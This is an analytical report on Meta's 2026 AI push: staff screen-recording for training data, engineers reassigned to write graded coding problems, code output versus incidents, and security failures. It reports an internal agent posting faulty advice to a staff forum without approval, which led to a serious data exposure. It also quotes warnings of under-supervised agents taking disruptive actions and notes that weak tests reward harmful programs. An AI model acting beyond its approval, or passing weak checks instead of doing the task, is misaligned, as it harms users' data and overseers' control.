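In September Meta began asking individual contributors in Applied AI Engineering, the new unit where many transferred engineers were producing training data, whether they would like to manage again. The switch was voluntary and was part of a reorganisation within the unit. The headline of Hale (2026), *Meta is begging some employees to step up and become managers again*, is much stronger than the request described. Tronco's account relies on Business Insider, which spoke to four people familiar with the matter,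 and Meta did not immediately respond to her request for comment.

Tronco calls the move a partial reversal, which seems right. It concerned one unit, and she gives no figure for how many engineers Meta asked or how many agreed. The move also isn't strong evidence against pods in general. Meta had hurriedly filled Applied AI Engineering with people from across the company, many of whom had not chosen to be there, and had given them unfamiliar work. Such a group needs more management than four senior engineers who picked their own project.

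The request suggests that the unit had too few managers and that neither pod leads nor software had made up for the shortage. Meta could look for more managers within the unit, because some of its individual contributors had been managers before their transfer.

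## Employees as a source of training data

Meta's AI models had to get better at the company's daily work before agents could take it over, so Meta needed examples of people doing that work. In spring 2026, it began collecting them from its own employees. It installed software that recorded how US staff used their computers. It also moved thousands of people to AI work, many of them to a unit where engineers wrote exercises for AI models.

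### Recording how staff use their computers

On 21 April, a research scientist at Meta told colleagues in an internal channel about a tool called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). The tool would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on US employees' work computers and take occasional snapshots of their screens, according to a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld. It would run only in work-related apps and websites, but RTÉ reported that there were hundreds of these websites, including Google, LinkedIn, Wikipedia, GitHub and Slack.

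According to the memo, Meta's models had trouble with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

A model that can write software can still struggle with a menu, because language models learn mainly from text. The internet holds an enormous amount of text and code, but very little that shows where people move their mouse. Computer users know that an open menu may cover the next field, or that the right option may be further down the list, but hardly anybody writes this down.

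Meta has not described how it trained models on the recordings, or how it meant to. The standard method for this kind of data is imitation learning, in which a model learns to predict what a person did next. Suppose an employee opens an internal settings page and turns on the button that hides a group's posts, for users in Canada only. Training on that recording would go roughly like this:

1. The software logs each mouse movement, click and key press with its time, and saves snapshots of the screen.
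2. A program condenses the log into a sequence of screens and actions. Hundreds of mouse positions become "click on the country menu", and six key presses become "type Canada".
3. A person or another AI model adds the goal, because the log shows what the employee did but not why.
4. The model being trained receives the goal, the current screen and the actions so far, and gives a probability to each possible next action. The training program then adjusts the model so that the employee's actual choice becomes more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 3.0 if the model gave the right click a 5% chance and about 0.1 if it gave it 90%.
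5. After a great many examples, the model can work without the employee. It runs in the same loop as a coding agent, but receives pictures of the screen and answers with clicks and key presses.

Step 4 works best with a screenshot taken at the moment of each click. MCI took screenshots only occasionally, so many recorded clicks may have had no matching screenshot, which would make them much less useful.

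Imitation also has the well-known weakness that errors compound over long tasks. If an agent picks the right action 98% of the time, it completes a 30-action task without a mistake only 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). At 99.5% per action, it does so 86% of the time. A mistake also leaves the agent on a screen that competent employees seldom reach, so its training data has few examples of how to recover.

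Employees' corrections of agents help with this, and Meta wanted to collect those too. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote in a memo the day before the MCI announcement that agents should "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". If an agent chooses Chad in the country menu and the employee changes it to Canada, the recording contains both the mistake and the correction.

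### Safeguards, exemptions and the right to refuse

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that the company would use the recordings only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance. He said safeguards protected "sensitive content", but did not say which data the software would leave out.

Bosworth told staff, "There is no option to opt out," according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that employees feared the software would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. The software also drained laptop batteries, and Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* describes people whose home internet use surged because the software sent so much data.

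In June Meta began letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. It told staff in a memo, quoted in Allwork.Space's *Meta scales back employee tracking plan after internal backlash* (2026), that it remained confident in its privacy protections but had heard their concerns about personal data, battery life and control over when the software was recording.

Meta also widened the exemptions. According to heise online's *After protests*, which cites The Information, staff could apply for one if they handled sensitive content, feared bandwidth problems when working from home, or had limited access to power while working in the field. These grounds don't cover employees who want an exemption only because they object to training an AI model, and the new rules offered most people no more than half an hour of privacy.

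The same memo said that the system summarised what people did instead of recording their exact words, and that strict controls let only a few engineers see the raw data. Summaries would protect privacy somewhat and still be useful for training, since an agent can learn how to send a meeting reply without knowing what the reply said. But a screenshot may show the words anyway, and if a few engineers could see raw data, Meta was evidently storing it.

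### The petition and the law

By the time Meta offered the pause button, more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against MCI. The number later passed 1,800, according to Business Standard, or about 2.6% of the roughly 70,000 people who remained at Meta after the May layoffs. The share must have been higher among recorded employees, since the software ran only in the United States. Signing also took some courage, because the company was choosing whom to lay off.

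The signatories objected over consent and security. In a widely shared note, an engineer argued that taking data from people's screens without their consent was exploitation. On security, WIRED's report *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes the petition's warning about "the potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure". The 30-minute pause did not satisfy opponents, who kept demanding that Meta scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever".

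American law gave employees little protection. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that no federal law limits how far employers can monitor workers, and that state laws at most require employers to inform them in broad terms. Valerio De Stefano of York University in Toronto thought European law would probably prohibit the practice. He expected it to conflict with the EU's data protection regulation, and German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime.

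This may be why Meta confined the recording to US staff, although the company has not said so. The restriction might not have kept European data out entirely, because a message from a colleague in Milan could appear on a recorded screen in California.

Efforts to organise workers gained support in the same months, according to TechSpot. But accounts of the dispute mention no lawsuit or formal union challenge to MCI, so the pressure on Meta came from its own staff and the press.

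### The pause

On Monday 22 June a Meta engineer issued an internal security notice saying that anyone in the company could access databases of MCI recordings. Employees posted angry comments on internal forums, and Meta paused the programme that day. It told a reporter about the pause before it told employees, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*.

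Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, said the company had "no indication at this time" that any employee had improperly looked at the data. This is consistent with the engineer's notice, which was about who could open the databases. Weeks earlier, Meta had assured staff that strict controls kept all but a few engineers out.

The contents of the databases are less clear. Business Standard, drawing on Business Insider, mentions private conversations. OECD's *Meta Pauses AI Employee Monitoring Program After Internal Data Leak* (2026) adds performance metrics, which would matter a good deal to staff, but an AI system wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence.

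For weeks, Meta had made only small concessions in response to the petition, but it stopped recording on the day of the security notice, so the exposure looks like the immediate cause of the pause. The petition probably made it harder to continue recording afterwards, since it had predicted this kind of failure.

Recording had not resumed by mid-September. Meta described the programme as suspended rather than cancelled, and indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back. The programme angered employees and created a security problem, and Meta has not said whether it used any of the recordings to train a model.

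### Moving 7,000 people to AI work

The second programme required much more of its participants. In March, Meta set up Applied AI Engineering to build tools, data pipelines and tests for its AI models (Jungco, 2026, *Meta Builds New AI ‘Data Engine’ Teams to Train Smarter Models*). The new unit would work alongside Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops the models. According to Reuters, Meta's larger ambition was to make the models better at coding and then use them to build agents that could do most of the work of building, testing and shipping its products.

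Maher Saba, a vice president formerly of Reality Labs, ran the unit and reported to Bosworth. In April, Meta began transferring what it called "strong" software engineers to him. By June, the unit had about 6,500 engineers and product managers, according to WIRED's *‘Tell Him He’s a Piece of Shit’* (2026).

This figure is different from the 7,000 people whom Gale, the head of human resources, reassigned in May, though retellings often merge the two. Her memo, as Bloomberg described it, covered several new groups, some of which worked on AI products such as agents and apps, and Applied AI Engineering had been taking in batches of people since early April. Many people must be included in both figures, but neither shows how many people were producing training data.

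It is also unclear how much the transfers shrank Meta's other teams. Gergely Orosz estimated in June that Meta had reassigned 30% to 50% of the engineers on core product, infrastructure and security teams, according to The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’*. Reuters reported a smaller reduction of up to 30% in some engineering units, from transfers and layoffs combined. Both could be right if the worst-hit teams belonged to larger units, but the Reuters figure is safer to rely on.

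WIRED reported that the engineers Meta selected had to join the unit or leave the company, which is why some of them called themselves "draftees". Such an ultimatum is unusual in Silicon Valley, where companies compete hard for good engineers.

### Writing a problem that a computer can mark

Meta asked some members of the unit to write two complex coding problems a week that researchers could use to train or test a model.

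No example from Meta is public, but such problems have a common form. An engineer might start with a copy of a working app and write an instruction for the model to add a button that hides a group's posts for 24 hours. She then writes tests, which the model will not see, to check that the posts disappear, that other groups' posts stay, and that the hidden posts return after 24 hours even if the clocks change overnight. Finally, she writes her own solution to confirm that a correct program passes the tests.

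The developers can then use the problem for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries a task repeatedly and becomes more likely to do what worked. In a common version, the model makes perhaps 16 separate attempts. Each attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If four attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so a passing attempt is 0.75 above average and a failing one is 0.25 below. The training program makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. Nobody has to read the code, so the model can practise on the problem as often as the developers like.

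If all 16 attempts pass, or all fail, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing. A problem is therefore useful only if the model solves it some of the time, and people have to write harder problems as the model improves. This would explain another task that employees described to WIRED, making puzzles to test how reliably models from Meta and other companies could solve them.

Careless tests do harm because training rewards programs that pass them. If the engineer checks only that the posts disappear, a program that permanently deletes them will pass.

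The best argument for giving the work to experienced engineers is that few contractors can write a fair and difficult problem about a large software system, and Meta already employed thousands of people who could. Meta's own explanation was that it believed its engineers had "significantly higher" intelligence than outside contractors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Most people find the work soul crushing*.

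Having employees write problems was expensive. At the $400,000 a year assumed earlier for an average employee, someone who wrote two problems a week cost Meta about $3,800 per problem, not counting the work they stopped doing on their old team.

Engineers who kept their old jobs also supplied data. According to Mann's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*, Meta asked thousands of them to use its in-house coding agent, MetaCode, for everyday work so that its models would get better at coding. Engineers can produce this data without leaving their teams, but it is harder to grade automatically because real requests seldom come with a full set of tests.

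### "Draftees" and the way back

Three employees told WIRED, on condition of anonymity, that people across the unit were unhappy with the work and with how Meta had assigned it. One said, "It's literally the gulag," and complained of having no purpose and barely talking to anyone. Another found some of the tasks easy. The resentment became widely apparent inside Meta when an expletive-filled outburst interrupted a call open to thousands of employees.

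Three unhappy people are weak evidence about a unit of 6,500, but Reuters separately found internal posts that criticised the work as repetitive. Scores in Meta's half-yearly Pulse survey also fell sharply in these months, although they cover the whole company. The complaints are understandable. An engineer who had run part of Instagram now wrote two exercises a week for an AI model, work that had no users or product and that the engineer had not asked to do.

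Meta's leaders conceded that they had handled the change badly. Bosworth called it "atrocious", according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle, *Meta Acknowledges ‘Atrocious’ AI Reorg as Employees Protest Repetitive Data‑Training Work*. Zuckerberg wrote in a memo that recent changes had "caused distress" and that the company had made mistakes it planned to fix.

These apologies were for how Meta had moved people, and the company still defended the work itself. A message to staff quoted by WIRED called the work "critical to advancing our models" and suggested that people would stay in the unit only until Meta created other roles for them over the coming months.

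Some reassigned staff did leave the unit. According to Particle, Meta promised to let them apply for other roles. Politis, summarising the Reuters investigation, says executives let some engineers return to their previous teams. Permission to return was worth more than permission to apply, because staff could apply only for open roles, and Meta had closed 6,000 of those in the spring. Meta has not said how many went back. In September the unit was still large enough that Meta was looking for more managers for it.

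### Did the data improve Meta's model?

Meta told Reuters that data from Applied AI Engineering helped train an AI model released in July. The summaries of the investigation do not name the model, but it was almost certainly Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released on 9 July. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes "major gains" in coding and in using computers and other tools. Meta also launched an image generator that week, but coding problems would have been little use for training it.

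Muse Spark 1.1 was clearly better at coding than the original Muse Spark. Deutscher (2026), in *Meta to release new AI model with advanced coding capabilities ‘soon’*, gives the original model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering tasks, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* gives results for the new one. The other two columns show leading models of the time from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Test (score in %) | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
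|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.5 | 61.5 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | not given | 80.0 | 83.4 | 82.7 |

The new model overtook GPT-5.5 on the first test and came close to both rivals on the third. On DeepSWE, it scored more than five times as high as its predecessor.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the engineers' problems. Deutscher, citing Business Insider, reported six days before the release that Meta's coming model used an "order of magnitude" more computing capacity than Muse Spark. If that model was Muse Spark 1.1, as the timing suggests, the extra computing power could account for a good part of the gain. The new model could also take in about four times as much text at once, which helps with large software projects.

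Meta could measure how much the staff's problems contribute by training two versions of the model with the same computing power, one with the problems and one without, and comparing their scores. It has published no such comparison.

The claim that the data "helped" is still believable. The first engineers joined the unit about three months before the release, and developers typically use problems of this kind late in training, so there was time to use their work. The tests in the table also resemble the engineers' problems, and a model trained on such problems should do better on those tests. It would be surprising if several thousand engineers had produced nothing useful. But there is no way to show that the gain was worth taking them away from the systems they used to run.

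There is even less evidence linking the new model to the MCI recordings. The model improved at computer use, which the recordings were apparently meant to teach, but *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta trained it to choose between clicking and writing a script, whichever was faster or simpler. Recordings of people clicking would not teach an agent to write scripts, and an agent that can change a setting with a script does not need to find an option like Canada in a menu.

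### Were employees training their replacements?

Many employees believed they were training the systems that would replace them. The recording began a month before the layoffs, and Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reported that staff were anxious about both.

Reuters described the recording software as part of a broad effort to build agents that could carry out work tasks on their own. Bosworth's April memo described a future company in which "our agents primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. The Project OT planning document similarly put smaller groups of staff in charge of agents.

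Producing training data was also one of Meta's stated aims for Project OT, so the data work and the proposed cuts were part of the same plan. Employees did not know this in April, when leaders had told senior managers to say only that jobs would "evolve" because of AI. Their suspicion was reasonable given what they could see.

Meta's public statements do little to rebut that claim. Stone said the agents were meant "to help people complete everyday tasks", and he ruled out using the recordings to judge performance. Neither statement is about how many people Meta would need once the agents worked. The transfers in May are better evidence against it, since those people kept their jobs.

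But there is no evidence that an agent trained on this data has replaced anyone. MCI had been running for 29 days when Meta laid off about 8,000 people, far too short a time to collect the recordings, train an agent on them and hand over those people's work. The November round might have provided a real test, but Zuckerberg called off planning for it the night before those layoffs, and Meta paused the recording a month later.

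The risk also differed by job. Coding agents mostly type commands and edit files, so the problems that Applied AI Engineering was writing threatened engineers more than logs of mouse clicks did. Recordings of menus and forms would have been most useful for automating the work of people who use them all day, such as recruiters and administrators.

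## What AI agents did to Meta's code output and reliability

Project OT depended above all on coding agents, because much of executives' optimism in January was based on them. By early June 2026, the number of code changes to Meta's internal systems had more than tripled from a year earlier, while changes that gave users something new had risen by about a third. Major incidents had also increased, and staff were spending much more time on them.

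| Measure | Change on year before | Source inside Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% | Post by Andrew Bosworth, early June 2026 |
| Changes that reached users as new or upgraded features | +36% | The same post |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% | Other internal posts, undated in public accounts |
| Staff time spent resolving those incidents | up to +70% | Other internal posts, undated in public accounts |

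The Reuters investigation made all four figures public. *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) attributes only two of them to Bosworth, the chief technology officer. Most summaries give the last figure as 70%, but *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工* (Tina, 2026) reports a rise of up to 70%, which may mean that only the worst-hit teams reached it.

Meta declined to comment on the data. Bosworth's unflattering comparison is more believable than one from an angry engineer, because he had little reason to make agents look bad. He leads the Agent Transformation Accelerator, the group that is supposed to use agents to change how Meta works, according to his company profile, Meta's *Andrew ‘Boz’ Bosworth*.

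The 220% increase covers every code change to those systems, whoever wrote it. The Next Web attributes the increase to agents, which is probably mostly right. Zigler reports in *How Meta built the agentic infrastructure* that agents eventually submitted half of all code changes at Meta. His account draws on James Everingham, who ran the company's developer infrastructure and now heads an AI startup, so he has an interest in the story. If the share was also half in June, then for every 100 changes submitted a year earlier, agents submitted 160 and people submitted another 160. People alone would then have submitted 60% more changes than the whole company had a year earlier, presumably with a lot of help from AI tools.

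### The warnings in March and April

Infrastructure teams noticed problems early. In March, an internal post warned of "reliability warning signs" as the volume of AI-generated code grew. In April, another described under-supervised agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

No example of such an action is public, so this one is hypothetical. An engineer who wants to rename a setting will usually change it for one service, check that nothing broke and move on to the next. An agent with the same permissions can change it for 5,000 services in a few minutes. Human engineers give Meta some protection because they are slow and tend to get nervous before they do something drastic.

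Meta's engineers described a similar danger in a June article for @Scale (2026). The tools they use to rescue a failing service, such as emergency code fixes and traffic rerouting, can also destabilise it. They wanted infrastructure that was "safe by default for both agents and humans", which presumably means systems that block a dangerous command whether an agent or a person sends it.

Infrastructure teams were already worried about AI-generated code in March, when most of their colleagues were still there. The transfers to Applied AI Engineering began in April and the big layoffs came in May, so they can't explain the March warning. But they took engineers off their teams, including some who knew the systems best, which could easily have caused incidents or made them slower to fix.

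### A worked example from a base of 100

Compared with the year before, the number of code changes rose 220%, feature changes 36%, and incidents 40%, while hours spent on incidents rose 70%.

| Ratio | Calculation | Change on year before |
|---|---|---|
| Feature changes per code change | 136 ÷ 320 = 0.425 | −57.5% |
| Incidents per code change | 140 ÷ 320 = 0.44 | −56% |
| Incidents per feature change | 140 ÷ 136 = 1.03 | +3% |
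| Time per incident | 170 ÷ 140 = 1.21 | +21% |

The average code change became less than half as likely to give users a feature, and less than half as likely to come with a major incident. The drop in incidents per change fits badly with the idea that agents mostly wrote dangerous code. Code changes rose by 220%, feature changes by 36% and major incidents by 40%, so each additional change came with about 16% as many features as an old one and 18% as many incidents. One would expect something like this if many of the new changes were small and had little effect, good or bad.

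Users, however, had 40% more incidents, and they are affected by the total rather than the number per code change. Reliability hardly changed relative to the features they got in return.

If 70% was the figure for the worst-hit teams rather than the average, the typical incident took less than 21% longer to resolve, or perhaps no longer than before. If it was the average, several things could explain the longer resolution times. Engineers may have been repairing code nobody on the team had written, the faults may have been larger, or the person who understood the system may have been busy writing puzzles for an AI model.

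These ratios are only illustrative because the two figures may not cover the same work. The 220% covers internal platforms and infrastructure, while the feature figure may also include changes to the code of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

The figures for incidents and code changes may also cover different periods. If the incident figures came from a post in April, code changes may not yet have risen by 220%. If they had only doubled by then, incidents per change would have fallen by 30% instead of 56%.

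Many incidents also have causes other than code changes. In an article about predicting risky changes, Meta said that code changes cause the largest share of its serious incidents and that changes to configuration (the settings that control running software) cause many others. An agent can also cause an incident without submitting any code, for example by wrongly restarting a group of servers.

Even the 36% figure is ambiguous. The Next Web describes it as a rise in the *changes* that reached users as features, while TechSpot describes it as a rise in the number of *features*. If agents split the same work into more changes than people did, the first count would rise but the second would not. Nobody outside Meta has seen how the company counted either.

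### Why more code need not mean more product

Writing code is only part of making a feature. An engineer might need ten working days to release one, spending four on writing code and six on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and waiting for other people. If an agent makes the writing three times as fast, those four days become one and a third, and the feature takes seven and a third days. The engineer can then finish 36% more features in a year.

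The example's numbers are chosen to match Meta's, and the real split is unknown, but it shows that a gap as wide as Meta's can arise even if the agents write good code. If writing code took no time, the engineer would still need six days per feature and would finish 67% more features. For a team that has lost 60% of its people to maintain its output, each remaining engineer must finish 150% more. With this split, agents could achieve that only by also taking over a lot of the other six days of work.

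Code review is the most obvious place for work to pile up. If total reviewing time stays the same while the number of changes rises from 100 to 320, each change gets about 31% of the reviewing time it used to get. Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write in *AI in SRE*, a paper on keeping Google's services running, that human code review "cannot scale linearly with machine-generated code volume". In *Devs are coding faster. Coding reviews are eating the gains* (Evans, 2026), Purna Doddapaneni, a partner at the consultancy Bain, says the bottleneck has moved "from writing code to trusting it".

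Less careful review causes problems that show up later. The researcher Margaret-Anne Storey told LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, about startups that used generative AI to develop software very quickly until they could no longer change it correctly, because nobody understood it. Such a team may look extremely productive for months. Meta's systems are much older and larger than a startup's, and in spring 2026 the company was reassigning some of the people who understood them.

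Some of the delay is also deliberate. Product managers have to decide whether a feature is worth having, and teams that share a page have to agree on what goes where. The former Meta director Erik Meijer argued that users can absorb only so many features, so Meta may have chosen to release them more slowly than its engineers could build them. In that case, a low feature count would partly reflect good judgment.

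### Targets that reward AI-written code

Meta also gave its engineers a reason to submit more AI-written code whether or not anyone needed it. According to Particle.news' *Meta Accelerates AI Pivot With Training, Coding Targets and New 'Pod' Roles*, Meta set an internal target for 65% of its engineers to use AI to write over three-quarters of the code they committed (formally added to a project) from January to June 2026. Meta's guidance also tied performance reviews to "AI-driven impact", and the company provided an AI assistant to help write them.

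If all engineers commit the same amount of code, meeting the target means AI writes at least 49% of the total (0.65 × 0.75), even if the other 35% of engineers don't use AI.

An engineer can meet this target by using AI for code she would have written anyway, which is what Meta wanted. She can also meet it by having an agent tidy old files, add comments or rewrite working code in a newer style. This second kind of work raises the AI share and the number of code changes without giving users a feature. It is tempting before a performance review because it is quick and rarely needs anyone else's agreement.

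It is unclear how much of the 220% came from such padding. The target was for a share of code rather than a number of changes, so an engineer could have met it without submitting any extra changes. Meta did set one target for the number of changes. According to Mann, Maher Saba, the head of Applied AI Engineering, asked engineers across the company to submit at least one change a week written with MetaCode, the in-house coding agent. But his aim was to collect data for improving Meta's models, one change a week is very little, and the request may have come after Bosworth's post.

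Cornelißen argues that a company that judges productivity by lines of code or number of changes will inevitably find that AI is a success, because the extra effort shifts to review, checking and repairs, which those measures leave out. This seems right as advice, but it is only partly established as a description of Meta, because the company measured repairs but no figure for time spent on review is public. Bosworth also presented the feature count alongside the code count, so by June, at least, Meta's leaders were not misled by the larger number.

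### Is 36% a poor result?

Tina concludes that most of the new code was noise and little of it usable, and The Next Web writes that agents were producing "volume rather than value". Both treat the 36% increase in shipped improvements as a failure because they compare it with 220%. On its own, 36% would look rather good, since few companies of Meta's size increase the number of improvements they ship by more than a third in a year.

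Hiring explains little of the rise. Meta's headcount grew 6% during 2025, and if it grew at a similar rate over the period Bosworth measured, feature changes per employee rose by about 28% (1.36 ÷ 1.06). That is close to the 30% growth in output per engineer that Susan Li, the finance chief, reported to investors in January, although her figure covered a different period and she did not define output.

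The extra time spent on incidents doesn't cancel the gain either, because Meta's staff delivered 36% more feature changes in a year when they were already spending that time on repairs. Cornelißen wants companies to include that time when they calculate what AI has saved them. This is sensible if they are estimating savings from the amount of code, but subtracting the time from the feature figure would count it twice. The feature figure does not include the harm to users and advertisers when a service fails or data leaks.

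Changes to internal platforms can also be valuable without becoming features. Meta (2026) described in April how agents find and fix waste in its data centres. They can shorten an investigation from about ten hours to 30 minutes, then write a fix for an engineer to review. The programme they are part of has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power. Users would never notice such a fix, and in Bosworth's comparison it would count towards the 220% but not the 36%. It is not known how many of the extra changes were of this kind.

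So the gain was probably real, although feature counts are also easy to inflate and nobody knows how good the features were. But it was much too small for the harshest version of Project OT. With 36% more output per person, Meta could ship as many features as before with about 26% fewer people (1 − 1/1.36). That is close to the company-wide layoffs of 25% or more that one human-resources executive projected, but less than half of what a team facing a 60% cut would have needed. Even the 26% figure assumes that productivity rose as much for people who maintain existing services as for people who build new features, and the incident figures suggest it didn't.

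Whether these numbers had anything to do with Zuckerberg's decision is a separate matter. Bosworth published his about two weeks after it.

### What studies outside Meta found

A 2025 randomized trial by the AI evaluation group METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (Becker, Rush et al., *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in large projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after finishing they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

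That experiment had only sixteen participants and used tools from early 2025. Starting in August 2025, METR repeated it with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). The ten developers who had taken part before now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, with a plausible range from 38% faster to 9% slower. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks from the experiment that they didn't want to do without AI. Their reluctance suggests that agents had quickly become part of ordinary work.

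In August, according to The Next Web, Bosworth told employees to stop using AI gains to justify requests for time off, so some of them evidently felt much more productive. They may have been, but the gap between what developers felt and what METR measured makes that feeling poor evidence.

The closest match to Meta's figures is in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), a report by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work. The report used records from more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. Developers on teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more code changes, so they completed about 39% fewer tasks per code change (1.21 ÷ 1.98), a milder version of what happened to feature changes at Meta. Code reviews took 91% longer, and there were 9% more bugs per developer.

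The Faros AI study was observational, so the teams that adopted AI may have differed in other ways, and Faros AI sells a product for finding such bottlenecks. But METR and Faros AI measured different things with different methods, and neither found anything close to a tripling of useful work. Meta's 36% is at the high end of these results, and its agents were newer than the tools in either 2025 study.

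Evidence on reliability is thinner. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported on a study suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. Nearly every organisation that writes software has also had outages because of human code, and a yes-or-no count cannot show whether outages became more frequent. Sylvain Kalache of Rootly said in a conference talk, *From Vibes to Outages* (2025), that shipping more changes faster brings more incidents, and that releasing them in large batches makes it harder to find the one that caused a fault.

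Meta's figures fit Kalache's account quite well, showing more incidents and perhaps a longer time to resolve each. Many of Meta's pipelines release each change separately, which reduces the batch problem but not the number of changes.

### Meta's automated tests

One response to having too much code to review is to let software look for the faults. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 29 October 2026) describes how Meta now does this with a method it calls Catching Just-in-Time Tests. Each time an engineer or agent submits a code change, a language model writes new tests designed to fail if the change contains a bug. Ordinary tests are meant to pass, and engineers keep them for years to make sure that later changes don't break existing behaviour.

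Meta generates the tests in two ways. In the "intent-aware" workflow, a model infers what the change is for and how it might fail, then writes tests for those failures. For the button that hides a group's posts for a day, it might test what happens when the user travels to another time zone. The "dodgy diff" workflow treats the change as if it were a bug, without inferring its purpose, and looks for tests that expose any difference in behaviour between the old code and the new.

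This second method finds many differences that are intentional. For example, a test that looks for the group's posts in the user's feed will pass on the old code and fail on the new, because the button is meant to hide those posts. But if the posts have also disappeared from search, that may be a real bug. To tell these cases apart, Meta first applies fixed rules and then uses several language models to judge whether each failure is a false alarm. Engineers should see only the failures that remain.

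*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026), an earlier paper, describes the first deployment, in which Meta generated 22,126 tests. Automatic filters cut human checking by 70%. The team reported 41 possible bugs to engineers, who confirmed eight. Four of those would have caused serious failures.

So about one report in five was a confirmed bug, which is tolerable if each report takes a few minutes to check and an outage takes days to clean up. Eight bugs are very few for a company that makes as many changes as Meta. The larger deployment matters more. Thummala and colleagues write that the tests are now part of Meta's infrastructure and help engineers catch more bugs with fewer false alarms. If that holds up, it eases the review problem where it is worst, because the number of tests, unlike the number of reviewers, can grow with the number of changes.

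These tests would not have stopped the disruptive actions described in the April post, at least where an agent acted directly on running systems without submitting code. They also can't show whether a feature was a good idea or whether it was safe.

Agents can also help with repairs. In a talk listed by @Scale (2026) in July, Meta's engineers described an agent that had investigated more than 1,000 incidents in the systems that recommend posts. It cut the time between detecting a problem and limiting the damage by 60%, and agreed with senior engineers about 80% of the time. This can be consistent with the 70% rise in time spent on incidents, because the agent worked in only one part of Meta, and the 60% refers to elapsed time while the 70% refers to the working time of everybody involved. The agent also needs an engineer who can spot its mistakes, since it disagrees with senior engineers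 in about one case out of five.

Agents have become much better since the spring. Meta's model improved greatly at coding with the July release, and rival developers have released stronger models since. Gergely reported after the Reuters investigation that Anthropic and the software company Linear were letting agents fix bugs and clean up old code automatically, with better results than almost anyone would have expected not long before. People still had to review the results before using them.

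Bosworth's figures therefore describe the agents and working methods of the year to spring 2026, and Meta has not published newer figures. Better agents will write more code, and probably better code. Whether feature output catches up with code output depends more on how much deciding, reviewing and testing the agents can do. The tests Meta described in October are an early attempt at one part of that work.

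## Two security failures involving Meta's AI systems

Meta's major incidents rose by 40%, but the count doesn't show AI's role in any of them. Enough detail became public about two security failures from spring 2026 to trace how AI was involved. In March, an internal agent gave bad advice that led to data being exposed inside the company. From April to the end of May, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts.

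### An agent's advice on a staff forum

In mid-March a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The Information, which saw Meta's incident report and internal messages, reported that the agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Only the engineer was supposed to see the answer, according to The Verge, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026).

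The advice was wrong, and an employee followed it. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* identifies the employee as the person who had asked the question. Engineers then had access for almost two hours to systems containing sensitive company and user data that they were not cleared to see. Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, reports that Meta rated the exposure SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale. The top level, SEV0, is for failures such as the full outage of Facebook and Instagram in mid-June.

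Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that nobody had mishandled user data. A source told The Information that there was no sign that anyone had used the access. Clayton blamed the engineer who acted on the advice, saying the engineer could have made other checks and knew from a footer that the answer came from a bot. "The agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question," Clayton said.

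That is accurate of the exposed systems, since a person took the step that opened them. But posting on the forum was also an action, and nobody had approved it. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer who asked, that engineer could have checked it before anyone else relied on it. This might have made no difference, because it isn't clear whether the engineer meant to post the answer anyway.

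The footer was also a weak safeguard. Readers could see from it that a machine had written the answer, but not whether the answer was right. Meta was pressing its engineers to use AI for most of their code at the time, so they had little reason to be wary of advice just because it came from an agent.

Meta's ordinary access-control software probably failed too. One employee acting on one bad answer could expose sensitive data to colleagues, and Meta took nearly two hours to restrict it again. A stricter system might have refused the change or required a second person to approve it. Engadget says Meta's internal report listed other, unspecified issues behind the breach, and weak access controls may have been one of them.

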